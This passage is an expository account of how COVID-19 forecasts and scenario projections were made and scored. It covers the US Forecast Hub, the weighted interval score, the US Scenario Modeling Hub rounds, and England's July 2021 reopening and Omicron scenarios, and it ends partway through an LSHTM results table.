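Every week, teams from universities, companies and government agencies, along with some individuals, submitted forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next four weeks. In the last week of 2021 the Hub received 44 models. Its staff combined them into an ensemble on Monday evening or Tuesday morning, and CDC typically published a summary on Wednesday, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021).

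A forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles. Each quantile is a number that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. If a team's 2.5% quantile is 20 deaths and its 97.5% quantile is 80, its 95% prediction interval runs from 20 to 80. Case forecasts needed only seven quantiles but also covered counties.

The Hub first built its ensemble by averaging all the models' forecasts at each quantile. In late July 2020 it switched to the median, which a single extreme forecast barely affects. Every team counted equally. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) reported that the Hub's leaders also tried giving more weight to teams with better records, but that the gains were too modest to justify a change.

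The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that most models depended on explicit or implicit assumptions about policies, behaviour and the virus. Only 7 of the 28 models they evaluated explicitly assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. CDC (2021) warned readers that the assumptions about distancing "may not reflect recent changes in behavior". Many of the submissions were therefore in effect projections, but it is fair to score them as forecasts because that is what the teams had agreed to supply.

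### The weighted interval score

The Hub compared every model with a deliberately simple baseline, which a team had to beat to improve on the latest count. The baseline's central prediction for each of the next four weeks was the most recent week's number, and its intervals reflected how much the number had changed from week to week in the past.

The main measure of accuracy was the weighted interval score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to apply such scores to epidemic forecasts that give a set of intervals instead of a full probability distribution. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is

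IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. A team pays for the width of its interval and pays a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is steeper for a 95% interval (α = 0.05) than for a 50% interval (α = 0.5), because a miss should be rarer. For K intervals, a median m and an outcome y, the full score is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all the intervals] / (K + ½)

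Suppose three teams all forecast a median of 50 deaths but differ in how certain they are. Each reports a 50% and a 95% interval.

| Team | 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if 50 people die | Score if 30 people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 47–53 | 42–58 | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| Moderate | 40–60 | 20–80 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Vague | 25–75 | 0–100 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

If 30 people die, the moderate team's median is off by 20, which adds 10 to the sum. Its 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 and adds a quarter of that, or 15. Its 95% interval is 60 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 60 × 0.025 = 1.5. The sum is 26.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 10.6.

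The confident team scores best if it is right and by far the worst if it is wrong. Caution helps the vague team's score only slightly if 30 people die and hurts it considerably if 50 do. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains that a team gets the best score on average by reporting what it actually believes. If a team gives a single number with no uncertainty, its score is the size of its error, which here would be 20.

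Scores also rise with the number of deaths, so researchers usually divide a model's score by the baseline's, after adjusting for which forecasts each team attempted. A relative score below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Researchers report coverage separately, because a model can have a decent score even when its prediction intervals are much too narrow.

### Forecasts of deaths

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble had a relative score of 0.61, meaning its error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and no single model did better. Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, 17 beat the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

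IHME's entry had a relative score of 0.79, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes. Marchant and colleagues had found IHME's first forecasts overconfident, and the later ones evidently still were.

The ensemble made the best prediction less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its predictions, more consistently than any other model. A model with narrow intervals can score best one week and very badly the next, whereas a median of many models rarely scores at either extreme.

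Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Among teams that forecast all 50 states, predictions four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than predictions one week ahead. The baseline's error grew faster, with its average score rising from 35.8 to 70.1, so most models did better relative to the baseline at four weeks. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead, with errors 2.9 to 4 times those at one week. The largest part of the increase came from predictions that were too low, which suggests the teams had not allowed enough for another wave.

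Even the death forecasts were weakest when the trend changed. The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide.

Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only on surges. A team that predicted a surge every week would appear very accurate by that test. A fair test also includes the quiet weeks, when that team would have raised many false alarms.

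### Forecasts of cases

Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 of 22 beat it nationally. According to the abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

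Averaged over the whole period, the ensemble did at least as well in every state as the baseline, which repeats the last count. In individual weeks it beat the baseline more often than not, but Reich and colleagues found several weeks in which it did worse, especially during the Delta wave of summer 2021 and at longer horizons.

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of Rt to sort the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and trough phases. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals, was best in the troughs. It fell below 50% during the rising phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage below 50%.

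CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), updated on 25 November, gave a range of 1.1 to 2.5 million new cases for the week ending 19 December. CDC warned that such intervals might be too narrow, because more counts than expected had fallen outside them in recent weeks.

The forecasts were also poor at predicting direction. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and next most often for weeks when the epidemic was growing, so they tended to recognise a rise about when it was ending. Most forecasts predicted no clear change.

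Overconfidence made this worse. The baseline always predicts a flat line, which is necessarily wrong in a rising or falling phase, but it still scored better than most teams in those phases because its prediction intervals were wider.

One model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble on most measures. It combined three machine learning models using weights its team chose by hand each week, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the national, state and large-county levels. This is mildly encouraging for human judgement, but Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the hand weighting, the data or one of the three models accounted for the better results. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta, so it did not have to forecast two of the hardest turns in the epidemic.

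### Why CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

The Hub first dropped case forecasts for three and four weeks ahead from its official ensemble on 6 September 2021, and by 27 September it published case forecasts only for the coming week. Reich and colleagues describe an informal rule behind the decision, under which a forecast is reliable enough to publish if coverage of its 95% intervals never stays below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Death forecasts met this standard, but longer-range case forecasts did not. They settled on the rule after looking at the results, so it was not an independent test, but 50% is a lenient threshold for intervals that should contain 95% of outcomes.

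The short forecasts also failed when Omicron arrived. In the last set of case forecasts that CDC posted in December 2021, the ensemble had its worst score, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. The U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts*, published on 26 January 2022, gave low reliability as the reason for no longer summarising case forecasts and said they would return only after "sustained improvements in performance". Other accounts agree about the cause but differ on when publication ended. Lopez and colleagues give December 2021, while CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022.

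### Why deaths were easier to predict

Because deaths trail infections by weeks, most of the deaths in a four-week forecast come from infections that have already happened, and many of those infections are already in the case counts. Nearly all the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data. Teams forecasting cases had no equally good early signal. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys helped a little, but Reich and colleagues found that these sources helped most when cases were stable and often failed when cases rose quickly.

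Suppose people become more careful today and Rt drops from 1.3 to 0.9. If infections take about a week to become reported cases, the cases reported four weeks from now reflect three weeks of lower transmission. With a generation length of 5 to 6.5 days, a forecaster who missed the change would overestimate those cases by a factor of roughly three to five. The same mistake would hardly affect a four-week forecast of deaths, since deaths in Wuhan took about four weeks to peak after distancing began.

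Lopez and colleagues mention French forecasts of hospital admissions as another success, and these also used local case counts as an input. The good record for deaths is therefore poor evidence that anyone could predict behaviour. Teams mostly did not have to predict it unless they forecast further ahead than the delay between infection and death. That delay makes death forecasts more accurate but also less useful, because by the time one shows a surge, it is too late for a new restriction to prevent the infections behind it.

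### Behaviour, variants and reporting faults

Forecasters missed some turns in cases for reasons other than failing to predict behaviour. New variants spread faster, and health departments sometimes reported a large backlog of cases on a single day or revised old figures.

Reporting problems explain the least. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis of epidemic phases without the weeks whose counts health departments later revised, and again without the roughly 3% of weeks that contained an outlier. The results barely changed. These checks would miss a gradual shift in reporting, such as more people testing at home and never entering the official count, but a gradual shift can't easily explain why coverage collapsed within weeks and then recovered.

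Variants mattered in the Delta and Omicron waves. A model by Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria, used data on which variants were circulating and predicted the rises in cases fairly well, but it often overshot by a wide margin near the peak. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a deep learning model that used similar data and beat the CDC ensemble over a year, particularly three and four weeks ahead. That model also used mobility, survey and climate data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the variant data.

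The forecasts overshot at the peaks, as expected if the model accounted for the variant but not for people's growing caution. A model that overestimated the variant's advantage or underestimated immunity would also overshoot, so the overshoot does not prove that explanation.

The winter wave of 2020 is better evidence that forecasts could fail without a new variant. Coverage had already collapsed by November, and the earliest variant-driven wave that Cramer and colleagues single out came in Michigan the following spring. The likely causes that remain are season and behaviour, which are hard to separate because cold weather also changes where people meet.

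People's reactions to the published forecasts probably don't explain the main pattern of errors. If people had become more careful when forecasts showed a rise and relaxed when they showed a fall, cases would have come in below the forecasts on the way up and above them on the way down. Instead, the teams' forecasts were mostly too low while cases rose and too high while they fell. People's reactions may still have had some effect, but it was too weak to reverse the errors that came from following the recent trend.

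We do not know how much of the remaining error was due to behaviour. To measure it, researchers would need to run the same model with and without a behavioural response, and the Hub did not collect such experiments. Three of the 26 case models assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Of those three, only Columbia University's beat the baseline for both the states and the nation, so including a change in behaviour was not enough by itself. The forecaster also had to get its size and timing right. However, *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) found that models which projected people's reactions tended to forecast deaths more accurately over longer horizons.

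### The Hub in 2025 and 2026

CDC stopped publishing death forecasts in March 2023. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) said that even the ensembles had not reliably predicted rapid changes and should not be used for decisions about the timing of such changes. The Hub stopped accepting submissions in May 2024 while its staff updated the infrastructure.

The Hub has since resumed on a smaller scale and with different targets. It now forecasts hospital admissions and, since June 2025, the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. CDC added the emergency department forecasts to its public reports in February 2026. Emergency department visits tend to change one to two weeks before admissions do, so they may give the admission forecasts some of the early warning that case counts once gave the death forecasts.

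In April 2026, 11 groups contributed forecasts of hospital admissions and 3 contributed forecasts of emergency visits. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* covered the current week and the next two, down from the original four weeks. For the week ending 18 April, the ensemble predicted about 1,600 admissions nationwide, with a 95% interval of 910 to 3,000. Although the epidemic was quiet, the upper limit was more than three times the lower one. CDC also warned that the ensemble might not reliably predict rapid changes.

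## From forecasts to scenarios in the US Scenario Modeling Hub

The Forecast Hub's official forecasts covered at most four weeks, but a health department that orders vaccines or hires nurses has to plan months ahead. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub (2023), a sister project, explains that even the best models forecast poorly beyond three or four weeks because of changes in policy and behaviour, new control measures and chance events.

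In early 2021, nobody could forecast how many Americans would accept a vaccine, when governors would drop mask rules or which variant would come next. Modellers could still estimate how many people would need hospital treatment if 70% of adults got the vaccine, or if 80% did. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams at a time to make such projections, usually for three months to a year ahead.

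### Round 4, step by step

The Hub works in rounds, and its fourth, in spring 2021, dealt directly with behaviour. CDC wanted to know how much to stress vaccination and how much to stress precautions such as masks and distancing. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes how the round worked.

The designers began by choosing two uncertain factors, vaccination and adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions. Adherence covered both official rules and what people actually did. They then set two levels of each. For vaccination, each level was a bundle of assumptions:

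| Assumption | High vaccination | Low vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| First doses of Pfizer or Moderna vaccine per month | 50 million | 45 million |
| Protection against symptoms after one dose and after two | 75% and 95% | 50% and 85% |
| Johnson & Johnson doses per month | 10–20 million | 5 million |
| Highest coverage in any group | 90% | 75% |

Each team estimated the level of precautions in March 2021 and reduced it linearly from April, so that by September it was either 50% or 80% lower. Every scenario included the Alpha variant, which the designers assumed was 50% more transmissible than earlier strains.

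Six teams then ran all four combinations through their own models for the 26 weeks to late September. They made their own assumptions about anything the designers had not fixed, such as how well the vaccines prevented infection as opposed to symptoms.

Finally, the organisers combined the six sets of results for each scenario. Borchering and colleagues took the median of the teams' projections at each quantile, as the Forecast Hub did. The Scenario Modeling Hub later adopted a linear opinion pool as its main method, which averages the teams' probabilities instead. Suppose one team's 95% interval for weekly deaths is 1,000 to 2,000 and another's is 4,000 to 5,000. Averaging their quantiles gives 2,500 to 3,500, a range both teams consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives an interval from about 1,000 to about 5,000, which keeps the disagreement visible. The Hub drops the highest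 and lowest probability at each value before averaging, which narrows the result somewhat.

In all four scenarios, cases rose until May and fell sharply by July. Weekly deaths peaked at 7,000 to 11,100, depending on the scenario. Keeping up precautions made more difference when vaccination was low. The scenarios differed less in May than their labels suggest, because precautions declined gradually in a straight line. By the end of May, they had fallen by about 17% in one version and 27% in the other.

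The real wave was smaller and shorter than projected. Vaccination does not seem to explain the difference. Actual coverage lay between the two assumed levels in only 3 of the 26 weeks, and Runge and colleagues record that the next round was a response to slower vaccination than expected. Slower vaccination should have made the wave bigger, if anything. People may have given up their precautions more slowly than the designers had assumed, or the models may have overstated the effect of Alpha, but nobody has measured precautions well enough to say.

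### How to score a projection with conditions

A projection can miss because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these two causes. Many of them had run the Hub or contributed models, so they were assessing their own work, though fairly critically. The Hub ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. Thirteen teams took part overall, with four to nine in any one round. The Hub published 14 of the rounds, leaving out a practice round and one that Omicron made obsolete before its release.

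In most rounds, the scenario designers tried to bracket reality by setting one level of each factor above the eventual value and one below. Howerton and colleagues first checked these assumptions against later data, which they could do for 19 of the 28 possible factors. The designers had bracketed 14 of those 19. They did better with the properties of known variants than with vaccination. In Round 7 more people got vaccinated than either scenario assumed, and in Round 16 fewer did.

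Unanticipated variants were a bigger problem. They upset the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, becoming dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection period (the median was 16). This average measures only the timing of the variants, although people often remember it as how long the scenarios stayed close to reality. It would not have reflected a change in behaviour, such as people abandoning masks in the second week. Users also had less than 22 weeks to use the projections before such a variant became dominant, because an average of five weeks passed between the final design of the scenarios and publication.

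To test the models, Howerton and colleagues discarded every week after an unanticipated variant had passed 50% of infections. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. This left 292 weeks and 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. They scored the projections for these combinations as if they had been forecasts.

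The last two rows of the results table compare the ensemble's weighted interval score with those of two alternatives. A figure below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| The same for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to a flat line from the latest count | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
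| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Coverage near 80% is too low for a 95% interval, but it is respectable for months-long projections and twice what a typical team achieved alone. Performance also varied widely between rounds, which the averages don't show. In the worst round for cases, the ensemble's error was more than three times that of the flat line.

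In the comparison with four-week forecasts, the forecasters had the advantage of fresher data for most of the period, because they issued a new forecast every week. The scenario modellers benefited from having four attempts, since the evaluators chose which one to count after seeing the outcome.

Projections were weakest when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when planners most needed them. In those weeks, the ensemble's median projected a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time. Over all weeks, it got the direction right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

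The ensemble did unusually well during the first Omicron wave, when it beat the four-week forecasts for both cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues are not sure why, but they point to good early data from South Africa and to a variant that evaded immunity so widely that differences in past infection and vaccination mattered less. Behaviour was also fairly stable in those months. That fits the idea that changing behaviour is a large part of why long projections fail, though one wave can't establish it.

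### When the assumptions are right and the projection is wrong

Round 7, on the Delta variant, is the hardest case for separating scenario error from model error. Truelove, Smith and colleagues (2022) report in *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* that nine teams made projections from early July 2021. The scenario designers assumed that vaccination would level off at 70% or 80% of eligible people, and that Delta was either 60% more transmissible than Alpha or 40% more, a figure given in the paper's 2021 preprint.

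In the most pessimistic scenario, weekly cases peaked at 414,000 (95% interval 140,000 to 1,525,000), but the actual peak was 1.15 million. Weekly deaths reached 14,000, compared with a projected 5,900. For the first nine weeks, actual cases were above the 95% interval of every scenario.

Neither of the two chosen factors can explain this. Most later estimates of Delta's transmissibility fell within the assumed range, and the extra vaccination should have made the wave smaller. The error came from assumptions the designers had left to the teams. Eight of the nine teams assumed that immunity from vaccination or infection did not wane, which left too few people for Delta to infect. Howerton and colleagues add that people changed their behaviour in response to the lull in cases in early summer. This is also behavioural feedback, with people relaxing as the risk fell.

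The scoring method counts the omission of waning immunity as model error. If the designers had written "immunity does not wane" into the scenario, the same mistake would have affected the projection in the same way but counted as scenario error. The division between the two kinds of error therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to specify.

An assumption also has to be measurable before anyone can say whether it held. Howerton and colleagues found no data on precautions detailed enough to compare with the early scenarios, despite the records of mobility and policy. They treated all the assumed levels of precautions as equally realistic. Their evaluation therefore can't show whether an error came from how a model represented the virus or from what a scenario assumed about the public's behaviour, the distinction that mattered most in Round 4.

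Errors can also cancel. If the models were well calibrated, the scenario closest to reality should usually have scored best. It did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome (57%). Chance alone would give about 38%, by my rough count of one or two chosen scenarios out of four.

 In the other 18, projections from less realistic assumptions did better, so the Hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

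Rerunning the old models with the conditions that actually occurred, as Hellewell suggested, would be a cleaner test, and Howerton and colleagues recommend it.

In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) merge the four scenarios into a single projection, by taking the median of the four at each quantile, and score that. They object that picking the most plausible scenario afterwards can bring in further assumptions that readers don't see. Across ten rounds, the ensemble's merged projections were generally well calibrated and did better than those of individual models.

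Comparing the merged forecast with what happened tests the scenarios and the models together, so it can't show which of them failed. Merging also assumes that reality lies somewhere between the scenarios, and it plays down the extremes. If the upper limits for admissions in the four scenarios are 10,000, 12,000, 20,000 and 40,000, the merged upper limit is 16,000, which leaves out the 40,000 that a hospital preparing for the worst would want to know about.

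### Can a scenario be wrong?

Scenarios without probabilities are hard to refute. Modellers can point to the optimistic scenario if deaths are low and to the pessimistic one if they are high. If deaths fall outside all four scenarios, modellers can still say that they weren't forecasting, which is the excuse Hellewell complained about. Truelove and colleagues wrote that their Delta results "should not be understood as forecasts".

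The Hub's scenario projections are easier to check than most, because its designers published numerical assumptions in advance and its teams attached probabilities to the outcomes within each scenario. The Delta projections did poorly when checked, and Howerton and colleagues reported that they scored worse than those for any other period. Assumptions about precautions are much harder to check, because an assumption that nobody can measure can't be shown to be false.

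The organisers could also have assigned a probability to each scenario, which would have produced a forecast. They never did so, according to Runge and colleagues, partly because the Hub's main purpose lay elsewhere. Runge and colleagues sort the first 17 rounds by purpose:

| Purpose | Factors that vary | Question | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Measures under someone's control | Which measure works better? | 3 |
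| Value of information | A measure and an unknown | Does the best measure depend on the unknown? | 6 |
| Situational awareness | Unknowns | What may be coming? | 6 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Unknowns | Which unknown matters more? | 1 |
| Horizon scanning | Unknowns at their extremes | What surprises should we prepare for? | 1 |
| Forecasting | Unknowns, with probabilities | What will happen? | 0 |

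The argument that scenarios should be judged by their purpose, even if none of them comes true, is persuasive for the nine rounds that compared measures. But users of the six rounds on what might be coming needed some idea of how likely each scenario was, and because the scenarios came without probabilities, users had to supply their own.

A factor could move from one category to another. Runge and colleagues count vaccination and precautions as decisions in the first four rounds, because health agencies were working out how hard to push them. By Round 5, in May 2021, the agencies seemed somewhat resigned to whatever people chose to do, so both became unknowns.

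### Choosing a favourite

An official who is given four scenarios without probabilities can pick the one that supports a policy already chosen. Readers had treated a single scenario in Report 9 as a forecast, and four scenarios give them more to choose from. Runge and colleagues list as open issues both the risk of misleading decision makers and how to explain the difference between scenarios and forecasts.

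The best protection against a wrong assumption in a scenario is to vary a policy and an unknown together. Round 14, for example, compared booster campaigns for different age groups, with and without a new variant. If the broader campaign does better in both cases, officials who disagree about whether a variant will appear should still agree on which campaign prevents more illness. The better policy did not depend on the unknown in any of the six rounds of this kind. According to Howerton and colleagues, Rounds 14 and 15 directly informed the American decision to recommend new boosters for a wide age range from September 2022.

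The number of illnesses a campaign prevents may vary a great deal between scenarios even when they agree on the ranking, so agreement doesn't settle whether the campaign is worth its cost. Runge and colleagues also wonder whether six rounds without a reversal mean that the policies were robust or that the designers had picked unknowns that didn't matter to the decision. We should take the second possibility seriously, because more vaccination nearly always prevents more illness in these models. A question such as when to lift restrictions would have been a harder test, because a change in public mood could reverse the answer.

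### The response that a fixed scenario leaves out

In the Round 4 scenarios, precautions declined at a constant rate regardless of the epidemic's course. Borchering and colleagues warned that, with fewer precautions, some states could return to disease levels like those of late 2020. In that projection, people in those states keep relaxing their precautions at the same rate even as their hospitals fill up, unlike the customers Goolsbee and Syverson tracked in spring 2020.

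A fixed path therefore tends to exaggerate the worst scenario, and with it the difference between scenarios. It can also distort the comparison of vaccination levels. If fewer people get vaccinated and deaths rise, the public may become more careful. Low vaccination would then cause fewer deaths than projected but more months of restricted social life, which a table of deaths leaves out.

The projection can be defended as a warning about what would happen if precautions kept falling, which is useful even if people heed it. But a planner who wants to know how many beds to prepare needs a projection that includes how people will respond. Designers can include this by setting a rule for when behaviour or policy changes, instead of setting its course in advance. IHME did this when it assumed that restrictions would return at a certain death rate. Runge and colleagues also describe branching scenarios,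 in which the next stage depends on what participants decide. Organisations mainly use these in training exercises, and they quickly become too complex for several teams to run in a few weeks.

The Hub's practical remedy was to publish new projections often, with 14 rounds in about 21 months, so designers could regularly update their assumptions about behaviour. This limits how long a mistake lasts, but a six-month projection still depends on an assumption about how people will react in that time.

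In Round 7 the designers let each team decide how to model precautions, so a team could include a public response. But that response then becomes part of the team's model, and users comparing the scenarios can't see what they are assuming about the public.

### Scenario rounds from 2024 to 2026

The Hub now works mostly on vaccination policy. It timed its eighteenth round for a June 2024 meeting of CDC's vaccine advisers. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo and colleagues, 2025) describes the round, in which nine teams made projections for April 2024 to April 2025 under six scenarios instead of four. The scenarios combined two speeds at which the virus escapes immunity, 20% or 50% a year, with a vaccine recommendation for nobody, for people at high risk, or for everyone eligible.

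In the nineteenth round, eight teams projected hospital admissions and deaths from April 2025 to April 2026 under five scenarios for the timing and coverage of vaccination (*Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2026). The paper appeared as a preprint on 8 April 2026, as the projection period was ending.

CDC's forecasting centre contributes its own model to the Hub and uses scenarios in its outlook for each respiratory season. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* lists behaviour change among the topics of earlier rounds, but the seasonal outlooks have focused on the timing and size of the peak and on new variants. The approach has also spread to influenza and to Europe. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes a European hub, modelled on the American one, that began in March 2022 and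 asked teams for year-long projections for 32 countries.

The newer US rounds still include behaviour, but in a simpler form. For the eighteenth round, the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024) assumed that recommending vaccination for everyone would lead to the same coverage as in 2023–24. That assumption is reasonable when habits are settled, but it would be a poor one in a year when a frightening variant led more people to get vaccinated, or a public dispute over vaccines led fewer to do so.

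## England's reopening in July 2021 and the Omicron wave

In July 2021, ministers had to decide whether to remove the last legal limits on social contact in England, and in December whether to add new ones before Christmas. They had a new set of scenarios for each decision. Both times they chose the looser option, and the outcome was milder than most of the projections for that option.

The scenarios came from groups at the University of Warwick, Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). For the reopening, the groups took their results to SPI-M-O on a Wednesday, SAGE discussed them the next day, and the government announced its decision the following Monday (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022, *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*).

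### The projections for 19 July

The government had planned the final step of reopening for 21 June but postponed it by four weeks. The epidemic was still growing as the new date approached. The minutes of the *Ninety-third SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 07 July 2021* (2021) put Rt in England between 1.2 and 1.5, with 21,000 to 42,000 infections and about 400 hospital admissions a day.

SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) gave a range of sizes for the coming wave, because the size depended on how quickly people went back to normal. In Warwick's model, daily admissions would peak between 500 and 950 if the return to normal took about seven months, and between 1,300 and 4,800 if it took one month. In LSHTM's model, the peak would stay well below 2,000 if testing and everyday precautions continued to cut the risk per contact by 20%, but would approach the level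 of January 2021 if they cut it by only 5%. Small differences in vaccine protection mattered just as much, because a vaccine that prevents 94% of admissions lets through three times as many as one that prevents 98%.

All three groups assumed that behaviour would not respond to rising infections. SPI-M-O also ran four simpler scenarios in which Rt changed on 19 July to 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1. The epidemic did not start to shrink immediately in any of them.

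SPI-M-O said it could not tell which scenario would happen. Neil Ferguson was less guarded in a BBC interview on 18 July. He said it was very difficult to be certain, "but I think 100,000 cases a day is almost inevitable", as quoted in ITV News' *Covid wave 'may not peak until September'* (2021). He also thought 1,000 admissions a day were almost certain, and BBC News' *Covid* reported that he considered 200,000 cases and 2,000 admissions a day possible. The UK had just recorded more than 50,000 cases on each of two consecutive days.

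That was a forecast, because Ferguson attached no condition about what people would do after reopening. He had been more careful in Imperial College London's *Magnitude of third wave highly uncertain, suggests new analysis*. There too he called a large wave of infections inevitable, but he said it would be substantially smaller if people stayed cautious as infections rose.

Reported cases began to fall almost immediately and stayed far below 100,000 a day that summer. The forecast of hospital admissions was much more accurate. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021), England had between 500 and 1,000 admissions a day from mid-July. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so 1,000 a day across the UK would mean about 840 in England, which is within that range. The range also nearly matches Warwick's projection for the slowest return to normal.

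### Why cases fell in July

Ferguson's forecast can't have made itself wrong by changing people's behaviour. Infections take about a week to show up as reported cases, so the infections that produced the peak in cases had happened before he spoke.

Cases could have fallen because fewer people were tested, even if infections had not fallen. SPI-M-O's *Concerns for the next few months* warned that people might become more or less willing to take tests, and that closing schools for the summer would remove a large source of test results. Hospital admissions depend much less on who volunteers for a test. If admissions had kept growing by 3% a day, the lower end of SPI-M-O's estimate for the epidemic, they would have risen from 400 a day in early July to nearly 1,400 six weeks later. They stayed below 1,000, so transmission did slow.

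Immunity builds up too gradually to reverse an epidemic within days. Even at 42,000 infections a day, the virus would infect only about 1% of England's population in two weeks. But immunity from vaccines and past infections had already brought Rt close enough to 1 that a further cut of 17% to 33% in transmission would stop growth.

The contact surveys explain the lack of a surge better than they explain the fall. According to SPI-M-O, the regular CoMix survey showed that adults' contacts had changed little since the spring and were still well below pre-pandemic levels. A slow return to normal wouldn't cause the jump in transmission that the faster scenarios assumed, but unchanged contacts can't turn growth into decline either.

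School holidays began around the time of reopening, too late to start the decline, and their effect was probably too small as well. Imperial assumed in its model that closing schools lowered the reproduction number (Rt) by about 9%, which would reduce an Rt of 1.2–1.5 to 1.1–1.4. The holidays could still have kept cases from rebounding.

The European football championship ended on 11 July. Keeling and colleagues estimated how cautious people were each week and found that caution fell sharply during the tournament and then rose. Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, told Jayanetti, in *Why is Covid modelling so controversial?*, that the whole epidemic might have been different if England had not won a penalty in the semi-final against Denmark. He was exaggerating, but the end of the tournament would have removed some extra mixing. That alone would not have been enough to bring Rt below 1, because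 SAGE's estimates had been above 1 for weeks without changing much.

The remaining candidate is the "pingdemic", when the contact-tracing app told very large numbers of people to isolate. Alerts increased with cases, so the app added behavioural feedback that the scenarios had left out. At a hearing in March 2022, Medley called it "by far the most effective three days in reduction of transmission" of the whole epidemic, more effective than any lockdown (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022).

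The evidence for this is less direct than Medley suggested. He added that Google's data on people's movements showed hardly any change. Keeling and colleagues inferred caution from the course of the epidemic rather than observing it, so anything that slowed transmission and was missing from their model would look like caution. SPI-M-O was more careful than Medley, its chairman, writing that the alerts and changed behaviour coincided with the reversal and "may have caused" it. The end of the tournament and the alerts together seem to best explain the timing, with slow reopening and the holidays keeping transmission down afterwards, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

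Keeling and colleagues later compared Warwick's 2021 projections with the data and found that hospital admissions up to September had generally stayed within the 95% prediction intervals. They were checking their own work by eye, without a formal score, and the intervals were wide. Some of the agreement also came from errors that cancelled. The March projections left out Delta, which lowered them, but also overestimated how far people would return to normal at each step, which raised them. The team says it had "naively assumed" early on that behaviour would follow the legal rules.

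### The Omicron scenarios

Omicron reached England in late November 2021. On 8 December the government announced "Plan B", which asked people to work from home and required masks in more places and COVID certificates at nightclubs and large venues. Days later, *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021) presented LSHTM's scenarios for 1 December to 30 April, assuming no measures beyond Plan B. The scenarios differed in how well Omicron escaped existing immunity and how well boosters worked against it.

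| Immune escape | Boosters | Admissions | Deaths | Peak daily admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More effective | 175,000 | 24,700 | 2,410 |
| Low | Less effective | 306,000 | 45,400 | 4,350 |
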